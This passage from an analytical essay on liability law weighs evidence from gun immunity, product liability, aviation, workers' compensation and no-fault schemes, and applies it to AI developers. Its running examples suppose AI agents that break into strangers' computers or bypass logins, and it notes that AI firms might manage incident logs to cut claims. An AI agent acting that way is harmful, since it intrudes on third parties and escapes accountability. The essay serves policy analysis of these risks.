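The effect of the Act itself is much harder to estimate. It took effect nationwide on the same day, so there are no unaffected states to compare. Many states had already passed their own immunity laws, and courts were already rejecting many claims. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how many injuries the Act caused or prevented, or which safety features makers would otherwise have added. A rise in gun makers' share prices after the vote would reflect only what investors thought the lawsuits would have cost, which could be mostly damages and legal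 fees.

The newer state laws may not offer a better test, even though states adopted them at different times. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that states often pass several related gun laws within a short period, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one. The laws' wording also differs from state to state.

### Did lawsuits change the Glock pistol?

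A recent example of a possible design change involves Glock, whose pistols are among the most popular in the United States. A "Glock switch", a small illegal device that Glock does not make, turns many of the company's pistols into machine guns. Smoking Gun cites federal figures showing that police recovered 11,088 conversion devices for guns of all kinds between 2019 and 2023, more than half of them in 2023.

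Chicago sued Glock in March 2024, alleging that the company knew how easily people could convert its pistols to automatic fire and refused to change the design. New Jersey sued that December. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin Sues Glock for Design and Sale of Guns* alleges that the company has known of the problem since the 1980s, and that in 1988 its founder showed another inventor an early conversion switch that belonged to the founder. Between August and October 2025, courts in Minnesota, Illinois and New Jersey allowed suits against Glock to continue. California also passed AB 1127 that October, banning sales of easily convertible pistols from July 2026.

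Later the same month, Glock announced that it would discontinue most of its existing pistols and introduce a "V Series". In a statement that appears in Gun Tests' *Glock Discontinues Almost All Current Pistol Lines, Rolls Out ‘V’ Series*, the company said it had decided to reduce its range and concentrate on products that would bring growth. Its public explanation did not mention the lawsuits or the ban. Smoking Gun reported that an online reviewer, citing unnamed sources, claimed the new models would have redesigned parts to make them harder to convert. Everytown, a gun control group whose political arm sponsored the California law, cautioned that only testing could show whether the new design worked.

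The timing suggests that legal pressure influenced the decision, but does not show whether that pressure came from lawsuits or from California's ban on sales. The ban would have given Glock a strong reason to redesign its pistols even if nobody could sue it. The Shooting Wire, an industry newsletter, noted that rumors of a new Glock generation were circulating before the ban, and suggested that the company may have adapted a design it was already developing.

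The case shows that Glock still faced the threat of liability for its design after the Act, because the plaintiffs had found state laws that fit the Act's exceptions. The long wait for a redesign does not prove that immunity made Glock careless. If New Jersey's allegation is true, the company left the problem alone for about 17 years before the Act and for 20 years after it. Conversions also seem to have become much more common only recently.

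The dispute continued after the new pistols came out. By August 2026, New York, Connecticut and Maryland had joined California in restricting convertible pistols, according to the Post-Journal's *Second amendment groups sue New York over ‘Glock’ handgun ban* (2026). Glock then sued Connecticut, arguing that the state's ban should not cover its guns and is too vague if it does, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. In October, Delaware's attorney general sued Glock over how easily people can convert its pistols, according to Reynolds's *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case* (2026).

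### Naming who will not pay

Immunity is a form of assignment in advance, but it specifies who will not pay instead of who will. The loss then falls on the shooter or, if the shooter has no money, on the victim. In Hay and Spier's model, makers under this rule left out a worthwhile safety feature because customers could not pay for the harm. Strict liability for makers would be just as predictable but have the opposite effect on their spending on safety. The history of gun immunity is therefore poor evidence against naming a responsible party in advance.

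The exceptions give companies some reason to take care, but only in particular ways. Suppose a dealer can spend $10,000 checking buyers for signs of a straw purchase, which would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, and $5,000 analyzing its past sales, which would prevent another $20,000. If a statute requires only the checks, a dealer that knowingly skips them risks having to pay for the harm, so it will probably do them. It will probably not analyze its sales, even though that would prevent harm worth four times the cost, because it is still immune from liability if it doesn't.

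Some proposals would give AI developers immunity if they meet specific safety requirements. Like any detailed rule, such immunity would encourage only the precautions that the legislature listed.

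## Did wider product liability make products safer?

Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits, but American courts expanded liability for nearly all other products. Over several decades, they let more victims sue manufacturers and required plaintiffs to prove less. If liability makes firms invest in safety, this change should have had visible effects on product designs, accident rates or research budgets.

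### From the contract to the defect

In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach driver was injured when his coach collapsed. He sued Wright, who had contracted with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair, and lost because he had no contract with Wright. American courts adopted the same rule. A careless seller was liable only to its direct buyers, with a few exceptions, such as for mislabeled poison. A manufacturer that sold through dealers could therefore ignore most of the harm its carelessness caused, since dealers were rarely hurt.

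New York's highest court rejected this rule in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and one of its wooden wheels broke. The court let him sue Buick for negligence. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the flaw by inspecting it. Car makers now had a reason to check their suppliers' parts as well as their own work. Victims still had to prove what had gone wrong in the factory, which was hard for an outsider to do.

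*Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) concerned a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. California's highest court let the jury infer the bottler's carelessness from the explosion, much as Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an AI agent's break-in. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that the bottler should pay, but thought it should pay even if it had been careful. He argued that manufacturers could best reduce such dangers and could spread the cost of the remaining injuries across their customers. No other judge joined his opinion, so it had no immediate effect on what bottlers owed.

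Manufacturers could also disclaim liability in the sales contract, which was cheaper than making safer products. The standard contract for a new Chrysler car promised buyers little beyond replacement parts. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the buyer's wife was injured when the steering of a new Plymouth apparently failed. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the disclaimer and let her recover damages, although she had not signed the contract.

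Traynor's view became law in California with *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a man hit by a piece of wood that flew out of his power tool. The court made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Two years later the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarizes case law, put a similar rule in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, explain that the new claim depended on the product's condition, not the seller's conduct. A bottler now had to pay for injuries from defects its inspections missed, so it had a reason to look for better inspections, including ones no court would have thought to require. It did not have to pay for every injury, because the victim still had to prove a defect.

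### Back toward fault

A defect is easy to define when one bottle in a million is weaker than the rest, because a court can compare that bottle with the manufacturer's design. If every unit follows a dangerous design, the court has to decide what the design should have been.

California's highest court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a victim could win by showing either that a product was less safe than consumers expected or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. In 1994 it required the second test wherever jurors need expert testimony to judge the design. New Jersey's highest court went further in 1982 and allowed a claim over a missing warning even if nobody could have known of the danger when the product was sold. It largely retreated from that rule two years later. Liability for undiscoverable dangers cannot make a firm guard against them, though it might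 encourage research into dangers that are hard to discover.

The Third Restatement (1998) adopted a test for designs that resembles the Hand formula. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative, at reasonable cost, would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. For example, a lawnmower is probably defective if it lacks a $5 shield that would prevent $20 of expected injuries from flying stones. Restatements do not bind judges, but Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that courts often treat them almost like statutes. The Third Restatement kept strict liability for manufacturing flaws, so a bottler is still liable for injuries from a flawed bottle even if it took every reasonable care.

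An insurance crisis occurred between *Barker* and the Third Restatement. In the mid-1980s, insurers were paying out more in general liability claims than they collected in premiums, and they raised their prices or refused to cover some firms. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi counts 12 states that passed laws to limit liability costs in 1985, 22 in 1986 and 12 in 1987. Payouts then settled at about 80% of premiums. The legal scholar George Priest noticed that products did not seem to have become more dangerous when premiums jumped. If a firm's liability costs rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the risks of its products, the firm can learn little from those costs about which precautions are worth buying.

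### What happened to accident rates

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collected the main statistical studies of this period and found no clear sign that the growth in lawsuits had made products safer.

| Products studied | How liability grew | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| All products (Priest) | Many more lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s | No visible effect on general accident rates |
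| Small aircraft (Craig; Martin) | Makers' costs for claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Motor vehicles (Graham) | More liability for injuries in crashes, 1950–1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine (Manning) | From about 2 lawsuits a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | Vaccine essentially unchanged |

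These comparisons could easily miss a real effect. Most accidents do not involve a defective product, so even a large fall in injuries from defects might barely change the total. Many other things, including safety regulation, also changed over the same decades.

Graham looked more closely at five vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. He concluded that the makers had responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputations. Liability was never necessary for an improvement, but it contributed in most cases and sometimes made the improvement happen sooner. By contrast, Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large firms and found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. But the executives often could not tell from the lawsuits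 which design the courts wanted, which might explain how liability could influence design without visibly reducing accidents.

The theory of care offers another explanation. Most of these studies measure the effect of moving from negligence to liability for defects. In the basic model, firms take no more care under strict liability than under negligence, but they raise their prices and sell less.

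Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to rising liability costs. Pilots kept flying old planes or bought homebuilt ones, which have more accidents. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Flying small aircraft could therefore have become more dangerous overall even if manufacturers made each new plane safer.

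Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found a similar pattern across the states. According to Viscusi, they estimated that limits on liability prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles between 1981 and 2000. They argue that liability raises the price of goods and services that protect people, so people buy fewer of them. The figure is less certain than it looks, because the states that passed such limits may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully account for.

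### Do markets and regulators already do the job?

Polinsky and Shavell concluded from this evidence that product liability is probably not worth its cost for many widely sold products. Customers buy less from companies whose products hurt people. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an outbreak of *E. coli* in its juices in 1996. Regulators also set detailed standards for cars, drugs and aircraft. If customers or regulators have already led a car maker to install stability control, the threat of lawsuits adds nothing. Liability could still make prices reflect a product's risks, and it could compensate victims. But many victims already have insurance, and for every dollar that victims receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

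Polinsky and Shavell's argument holds even if juries make no mistakes, but only if customers notice the danger. They accept that customers may not notice when an injury is rare, appears years later or is hard to trace to a product. News media and regulators also give less attention to a space heater from a small local manufacturer than to a popular car. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability even stronger when the victims, like the wholesaler, are not customers.

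Public alarm can also hurt a company whose product was not at fault. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a federal study later attributed the acceleration to driver error.

Goldberg and Zipursky objected that the market can react too late. Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits also help customers and regulators learn about dangers, so both might respond less effectively without them. If liability and regulation duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

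Their most important objection is that none of the studies of cars, planes and vaccines observed a market in which manufacturers had no liability to their customers. Polinsky and Shavell questioned whether makers of widely sold products should be liable to their customers at all, even for negligence. Without that liability, someone whose toaster caught fire could not sue even with proof that the manufacturer had ignored the risk. But the studies examined only whether liability for defects had improved on liability for negligence.

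In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) maintained that the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many products. Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the accident studies cannot establish this. The studies are better evidence that making liability stricter adds little safety when companies already face negligence suits, customers who notice injuries and an active regulator.

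### The law that freed makers of old aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 came closer to providing the missing comparison. Annual sales of new small aircraft in the United States had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could be sued over one it had built in the 1930s. The act ended most such suits once a plane was 18 years old, if it had fewer than 20 seats and did not fly scheduled airline routes. About two thirds of the fleet was already that old. If an old plane crashed because of a flaw in its original design, the loss now stayed with the owner, the pilot, the passengers or their insurers.

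Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the Act to study how people behave when they can no longer sue. This is usually hard to measure because a change in liability affects both owners and makers. Owners who can no longer recover their losses have more reason to be careful, but makers have less reason to build safe planes, so the accident rate could rise or fall.

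Researchers could separate the two effects because manufacturers had designed the old planes long before the Act passed. In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after 1994, and adjusted for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture.

The chance that a plane would have an accident in a given year fell by about 11% when its maker stopped being liable, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error nearly half its size. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's own summary of the published article, gives 13.6%. The working paper found almost the same fall among planes that turned 18 after the Act passed, and no fall when the researchers pretended the Act had passed in 1987. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes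 suggested a fall of about 16%, but that could have been chance.

### More care or less flying?

These figures count accidents per plane per year, not per hour in the air, so they would fall if owners left their planes on the ground. The working paper found that the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. If the grounded planes had been as likely to crash as the others, that would account for a little under half of the fall in accidents. Average flying hours also fell by about 8%, but that result was not statistically significant. The survey behind these figures covered only two full years after the Act and grouped planes by model, so it could not show how much each plane flew.

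The share of hours that pilots flew at night, which averaged about 13%, also fell by roughly two thirds. Accidents at night are much more likely to kill someone. The survey cannot show whether pilots took more care by moving night flights to the next morning or reduced their activity by canceling them.

Accident records provide more direct evidence of care. Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because the planes involved should resemble a random sample of the planes in the air. After the Act, planes that had lost coverage were about 14 percentage points more likely to have had an inspection in the past year and 13 points more likely to have filed a flight plan. Their crews were 5 points more likely to be wearing seat belts, which make a crash less harmful but do not prevent it. Other precautions, such as regular reviews of the pilot's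 skills, did not clearly change.

Helland and Tabarrok conclude that modest reductions in flying and changes in the kind of flying explain most of the fall. It is less clear whether the Act saved lives. In the working paper, only minor accidents became rarer. In his summary of the published version, Tabarrok reports that there was also a decline in major accidents not involving mechanical failure, the kind pilots can do most to prevent.

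The result supports moving losses from makers to users when the users control much of the remaining risk and would suffer the harm themselves. Pilots met both conditions, and they also had plenty of safety information and a strict regulator. Their associations lobbied for the Act because they worried that manufacturers were abandoning the business. The hotel in the earlier example loses nothing when its purchasing agent harms a wholesaler, so it should not be expected to take the same care unless the law also makes it pay the wholesaler.

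The study also cannot show that manufacturers would design equally safe planes without liability. The Act left them liable for every new plane's first 18 years, and the researchers chose old planes because manufacturers could no longer redesign them.

### Liability and spending on research

Accident rates do not show how much firms invest. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared manufacturing firms' liability costs with their research spending and new products. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending by 15%, for example from 2% of sales to 2.3%. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were responding to lawsuits over design.

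This is the best evidence that liability can increase investment, but it has two weaknesses. Firms that develop unfamiliar products may attract more lawsuits, so part of the link could be research increasing liability, and Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. Research spending also includes work on making products faster, cheaper or more appealing, so a firm could raise its research budget by 15% without spending more on safety.

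Holding users liable can also affect what manufacturers develop. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Inventors there then patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where patients sue most often. A doctor who fears a lawsuit will pay more for a device that makes an operation safer, so reducing the doctor's liability also reduces the inventor's reward. The same effect occurs in Hay and Spier's model when customers can pay for the harm they cause.

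*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a different effect in medical implants. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw and breast implants began to sue the companies that had supplied the plastics and silicone, partly because some implant makers could not pay. Several large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices, although the suppliers' patenting of materials did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress protected most of these suppliers from such suits.

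The suppliers earned little from implants, so leaving the market was cheaper for them than making their products safer. An AI developer whose main business is selling its model to deployers would find leaving much harder. But it might still refuse to supply deployers in fields such as medicine if they brought in little revenue and a large share of the lawsuits.

### Judging products that nobody knows well

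New products may face more than their share of liability. Viscusi and Moore found that liability costs were higher relative to sales in industries with rapid technological change or many patents. New products may be more dangerous, but an experiment by Viscusi suggests that people also judge unfamiliar risks more harshly. He asked state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one, and some explained that companies get less blame for familiar dangers.

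Juries may also punish companies for studying risks. Chrysler calculated that a stronger door latch for its minivans would cost about 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for new tools, and decided against it. A jury later awarded $250 million in punitive damages. In one of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against lives, even though it had used the federal regulator's method and valued a life more highly than courts usually do. The experiment gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models.

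### From aircraft and vaccines to AI

AI developers start from a different legal position than the manufacturers in these studies. Hyperdimensional points out that software companies still disclaim liability in their standard contracts, as car makers did before *Henningsen*, and that victims have found it hard to sue them for negligence. The EU's revised product liability directive now covers software, but in the United States, extending product liability to AI could take developers from very little liability to a substantial amount. The studies of the 1970s and 1980s provide almost no evidence about a change that large, because the manufacturers in them already faced negligence suits.

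Two of the arguments for limiting manufacturers' liability are also weaker for AI. Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability is less needed when customers stop buying dangerous products and regulators already set detailed standards. Users may leave a chatbot that harms them, but they may keep using an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. An aircraft maker could do little about a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards at any time. Freeing that developer from liability for older models would remove a reason to fix them.

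The research on innovation suggests that moderate liability need not stop a new industry from investing, but that very high liability might. Viscusi and Moore measured the level at which liability starts to reduce investment, but they studied manufacturing firms decades ago, and nobody has found that level for AI developers. Even below it, a developer could respond to liability by spending more on research that makes its models more capable, without increasing the share that goes to safety.

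## Did no-fault schemes reduce accidents?

Most studies of product liability compare one kind of lawsuit with another. Workers' compensation is a closer test of assigning responsibility in advance. It replaced most negligence suits over workplace injuries with payments that a statute set in advance and required the employer to make, regardless of who was careless. Most American states made this change between 1911 and 1920, so economists can compare workplace deaths before and after.

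### What injured workers had to prove

Under the old law, an injured worker had to prove that the employer's negligence had caused the injury. Even then, the employer could escape liability with any of three defenses. Under "assumption of risk", the employer owed nothing if the danger was ordinary for the job or if the worker had knowingly accepted it. The "fellow servant" defense applied if another employee had caused the accident, for example by propping up a mine roof badly. "Contributory negligence" applied if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the injury.

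Few cases reached a verdict. A trial could take up to four years, and witnesses often worked for the defendant and feared losing their jobs. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) collected surveys of fatal accidents from the early 1900s. On average, about 43% of the families received nothing from the employer. The average payment across all families, including those that received nothing, was about 56% of one year's earnings.

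The system may have judged fault correctly despite these figures, since investigators at the time blamed employers for fewer than half of accidents. But families who received anything usually got only about a year's income, far less than they had lost. An employer deciding whether to buy a safety device could therefore ignore most of the harm it would prevent.

### What the new laws charged employers

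Under workers' compensation, an injured worker did not have to show that the employer was at fault, and the employer could no longer use the worker's own carelessness as a defense. According to Fishback's history of the program, injured workers typically received up to two thirds of their lost wages, often with a weekly cap. In return, most workers lost the right to sue their employer. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a typical worker killed on the job received weekly payments worth about two and a half years of his income. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that accident payments as a share of wages rose by 75% to 200%.

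Employers passed some of this cost on to nonunion workers through lower wages. They still had an incentive to prevent accidents, because an employer with fewer accidents had less to pay.

Insurance was a bigger threat to the incentive, since most employers bought it. Insurers can preserve the incentive through experience rating, which ties each employer's premium to its own accident record. Suppose blade guards would cost a sawmill $5,000 a year and prevent $8,000 of claims. If the insurer charges every sawmill the industry average, the guards save this mill almost nothing. If the premium fully reflects the mill's own claims, the guards save it $8,000, so it installs them. If only half of the reduction in claims reaches the premium, the mill saves $4,000, which is less than the guards cost, so it doesn't install them.

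Early experience rating was only partial. Insurers set a base premium from each industry's average record, then adjusted it for individual firms based on inspections and, less accurately, on their past accidents.

### Fewer deaths at machines, more in coal mines

Fishback and Kantor summarize the main studies of what happened next, by Chelius, Buffum and Fishback himself.

| Study | Deaths examined | Change linked to workers' compensation |
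|---|---|---|
| Chelius (1976) | Machinery accidents, 26 states, 1900–1940 | Fell |
| Buffum (1992) | The same accidents, with more control variables | Fell, but in some versions by less and not significantly |
| Fishback (1987) | Coal mining, 23 states, 1903–1930 | Rose 20% to 23% in states with a public insurance fund; smaller and not significant elsewhere |
| Fishback (1992) | Coal mining, 23 states, 1903–1930 | Rose 28% |
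| Buffum (1992) | Coal mining, slightly different sample | Rose 19% |

The coal results are more reliable because federal agencies collected figures on deaths, workers, days and hours in the mines. Chelius had to divide machinery deaths by each state's whole labor force, even though some states used far more machines than others. Better reporting may explain part of the rise in coal mining deaths, but it probably doesn't explain why coal and machinery deaths moved in opposite directions.

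Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on blades and gears, and a foreman could check on sixty workers in about two hours. In a coal mine, visiting sixty men took a day because they worked in separate underground rooms. The roof of a room could become dangerous at any time, and the miner was best placed to notice. But mines paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped loading coal to set new props lost money.

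These invented figures show how one law could make the factory safer and the mine more dangerous. In both places, accidents cost workers an average of $3,000 a year if nobody takes the precaution. The employer pays $500 of this under the old law and $2,000 under workers' compensation.

| | Factory | Coal mine |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Employer installs guards | Miners set props |
| Cost of the precaution | $1,000 | $1,500 in lost pay |
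| Loss to that party without it, under the old law | $500, so no guards | $2,500, so miners set props |
| Loss to that party without it, under workers' compensation | $2,000, so it installs guards | $1,000, so miners skip the props |

The mine owner would now gain $2,000 if the miners set their props, but hiring enough supervisors to make sure they do might cost $5,000, so the owner pays the claims instead. Real mine owners responded to the new laws with safety training and first-aid teams, which lowered their premiums but did not keep miners from taking more risks.

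The prospect of compensation could lead miners to take more risks because few accidents were deadly. Only one in every 50 to 100 mining accidents was fatal, and miners who hurried mostly risked a bruise or a broken limb. Fishback and Kantor argue that miners were not worse off, because they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. That is true in the example, where skipping the props gains the miners $500, but it costs the owner $2,000.

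### Was it the method or the amount?

Workers' compensation removed the need to establish fault, and it also made employers pay more. Employers' liability laws, which many states had passed, help to separate the effects of these two changes. Under these laws, courts still judged fault after an accident and required proof of negligence, but employers were more likely to lose because the three defenses were limited.

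Employers' liability laws, under which courts judged fault, had similar results. Chelius found that they also reduced machinery deaths, and Buffum found that a federal law of this kind reduced railroad accidents. In coal mining, the laws were associated with a 20% rise in deaths in Fishback's 1992 study and a 25% rise in Buffum's. Moving more of the loss from workers to employers apparently had much the same effect whether a statute assigned it in advance or a court judged fault afterward. This suggests that who bore the loss, and whether they could prevent it, mattered more than the method of assigning it. The comparison cannot rule out an effect of the method, however, because the two kinds of law raised payments by different amounts.

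### Benefits and premiums in modern workplaces

By the 1980s every state had workers' compensation, so researchers could no longer compare states with and without it. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) examined how death rates varied with benefits, using a 1982 household survey and federal records of deaths at work. They estimated that death rates would rise by more than 20% without the program. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the differences in benefits in their data, but it implies that higher premiums led employers to prevent more deaths than were caused by any decrease in workers' caution. *It may cost an arm and a leg*, a 2021 study of state death rates from 2015 to 2017, also found fewer deaths where benefits were higher, though those states may be safer for other reasons.

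Most modern studies find that nonfatal injuries, by contrast, become more common when benefits rise. A worker can exaggerate a sore back or report an injury that would once have gone unreported, but cannot fake a death. Employers also have more reason to prevent deaths, because each one costs them much more than a sprain.

If premiums motivate employers, safety should improve most where premiums closely follow each firm's record. Insurers usually rate large firms more closely than small ones. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (Ruser, 1985) used this difference to study 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. It found some support for the prediction that higher benefits would raise injury rates less in larger firms.

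*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) reviewed the later research. It found moderate evidence from six studies that introducing experience rating reduces the frequency of injuries, and moderate evidence from seven studies that a higher degree of experience rating reduces both their frequency and their severity.

However, these studies often count claims, and an employer can reduce claims without reducing injuries. In 2004, Ontario tied premiums much more closely to firms' records. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, followed 21,558 firms and found that several kinds of claim fell afterward. But claims had already been falling, and the uneven results suggested that some firms had concentrated on managing claims and costs. A firm can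 do that by disputing a claim or bringing an injured worker back sooner.

### No-fault car insurance

No-fault car insurance also pays victims regardless of who was careless, but it charges a different party. Suppose one driver runs a red light and breaks another driver's arm. Under negligence, the careless driver or that driver's insurer owes the victim damages. Under no-fault, the law decides in advance that the victim's own insurer pays, and the victim can sue only if the injury passes a threshold, which may be a sum of money or a description of how serious the injury is.

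Massachusetts adopted a no-fault system in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. States that limited lawsuits also required drivers to buy insurance, usually from the same date, which can also affect how people drive. To separate the effects of the two policies, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits.

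According to a 2003 working paper, limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if the limits applied nationwide. Deaths also rose more where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if the limits were the cause. But when the researchers looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

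Other studies disagree. In 1982, Landes found that no-fault had increased deaths, but Zador and Lund repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other teams found no significant effect. *Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) examined the 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976, using data from 1967 to 1989. It found no evidence that fatal accidents had increased, and no link between no-fault and either the overall accident rate or the rate of driver negligence. By contrast, research described by Knowledge at Wharton found death rates 5.5% to 9.9% higher under no-fault.

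Canada has a wider range of schemes. *Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008) compared four provinces that had adopted no-fault with three that had not, and found about 5% more fatal accidents under no-fault. The increase was 6.29% in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people could not sue however badly they were hurt. It was 4.11% in Saskatchewan, which allowed suits above a set sum of money, and was not statistically significant in Ontario, which allowed suits for injuries that met a written description. With only four no-fault provinces, other differences between them could explain this pattern.

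On balance, the evidence suggests that deaths rose slightly where no-fault removed most lawsuits, but it is not conclusive. A large effect would be surprising, because careless drivers also risk their own lives, fines and prison, and under negligence their insurers already paid most of the damages. Lawsuits deterred insured drivers mainly through the threat of higher premiums, and a no-fault insurer could keep that threat by charging careless drivers more.

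### The vaccine injury fund

Congress created another kind of no-fault scheme in 1986, after lawsuits over the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine multiplied. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, people who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must first claim from a federal fund, but they need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. They may reject the decision and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue that the vaccine's design was defective.

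A tax on vaccines pays for the fund that compensates victims. In 1997 Congress set the tax at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A manufacturer that halves its vaccine's side effects still pays the same tax, so the scheme doesn't reward the improvement.

The limited evidence does not show that vaccines became less safe. During the 1990s, a new pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one for American infants, even though the Act had already restricted lawsuits. Earlier lawsuits may have encouraged manufacturers to develop it, and federal health officials recommended the change. No comparable group of American childhood vaccines was outside the fund, so nobody can tell how much safer vaccines would have become under ordinary liability. Regulators must also approve every vaccine before anyone can sell it, so the fund is a poor guide to products that need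 no such approval.

### Charging the party that can prevent the harm

No-fault schemes differ in how much an accident costs the party that could have prevented it. Workers' compensation raised the cost of accidents for factory owners, who could guard their machines. No-fault car insurance lowered the cost of a crash for the driver who caused it. The vaccine tax is the same however safe the vaccine is. Evidence that one scheme raised or lowered accidents is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the others.

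A public fund for victims of AI agents would likewise encourage testing only if each firm's fee rose with the harm its agents caused. Experience rating could set such a fee, but it works best for frequent accidents. In early manufacturing, a thousand workers suffered about 120 temporary injuries and two deaths a year, so a large employer soon had a record that an insurer could use. Agents that bypass logins may cause enough incidents to produce such a record, but for a disaster that has never happened, the insurer would have to rely on inspections and tests. AI firms may also control the logs that show an incident took place, which would make it easier to reduce claims without reducing harm.

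The result in the coal mines resembles one in Hay and Spier's model, in which customers take no precautions if the maker pays for all the harm. A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can watch its users, much as the factory foreman watched the workers. A developer that has published its model's weights is more like the mine owner, who had to pay for accidents in rooms that were too expensive to supervise.

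## Who invests more in AI safety in economic models, and under which rule?

The user of an AI system usually can't see how much its developer spent on making it reliable, whereas a factory owner could see whether a blade had a guard. Many users are also responsible for catching the system's mistakes. Economists have begun to include these features in models of liability. Their results show what developers and users would do if the models' assumptions held, but none of the results are based on data about what AI firms spend on safety.

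### When users cannot see how accurate an AI is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a professional, such as a doctor or an architect, who asks an AI whether to take a risk that could hurt someone else. A November 2025 version of the paper had the same main results. In one example, the risky option earns the professional 4, but there is a 30% chance of bad conditions, in which a third party loses 20 and the professional loses 4 in reputation. Without AI, taking the risk would lead to an average combined loss of 3.2 (4 − 0.3 × 24 = −3.2), so the professional should choose a safe option worth 0.

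The AI recommends one of the two options. Its accuracy is the chance that it is working from sound information, in which case its recommendation is right. Otherwise it is hallucinating and is right half the time, so an AI with 40% accuracy gives the right answer 70% of the time. Before following a recommendation to take the risk, the user can spend 0.2 on checking it, which exposes a hallucination 80% of the time. Everyone knows the AI's baseline accuracy. The developer can pay to raise it, but nobody else can see whether the developer has done so.

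If the user is liable, the user bears every cost of the decision, including the third party's loss, and so checks the AI's output exactly when checking is worthwhile. In the illustration, that is when accuracy is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range the AI isn't worth using, and above it hallucinations are too rare to be worth looking for. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because users pay for the accuracy they expect and the developer can't charge more for an improvement they don't see. Users realize this and expect only the baseline accuracy.

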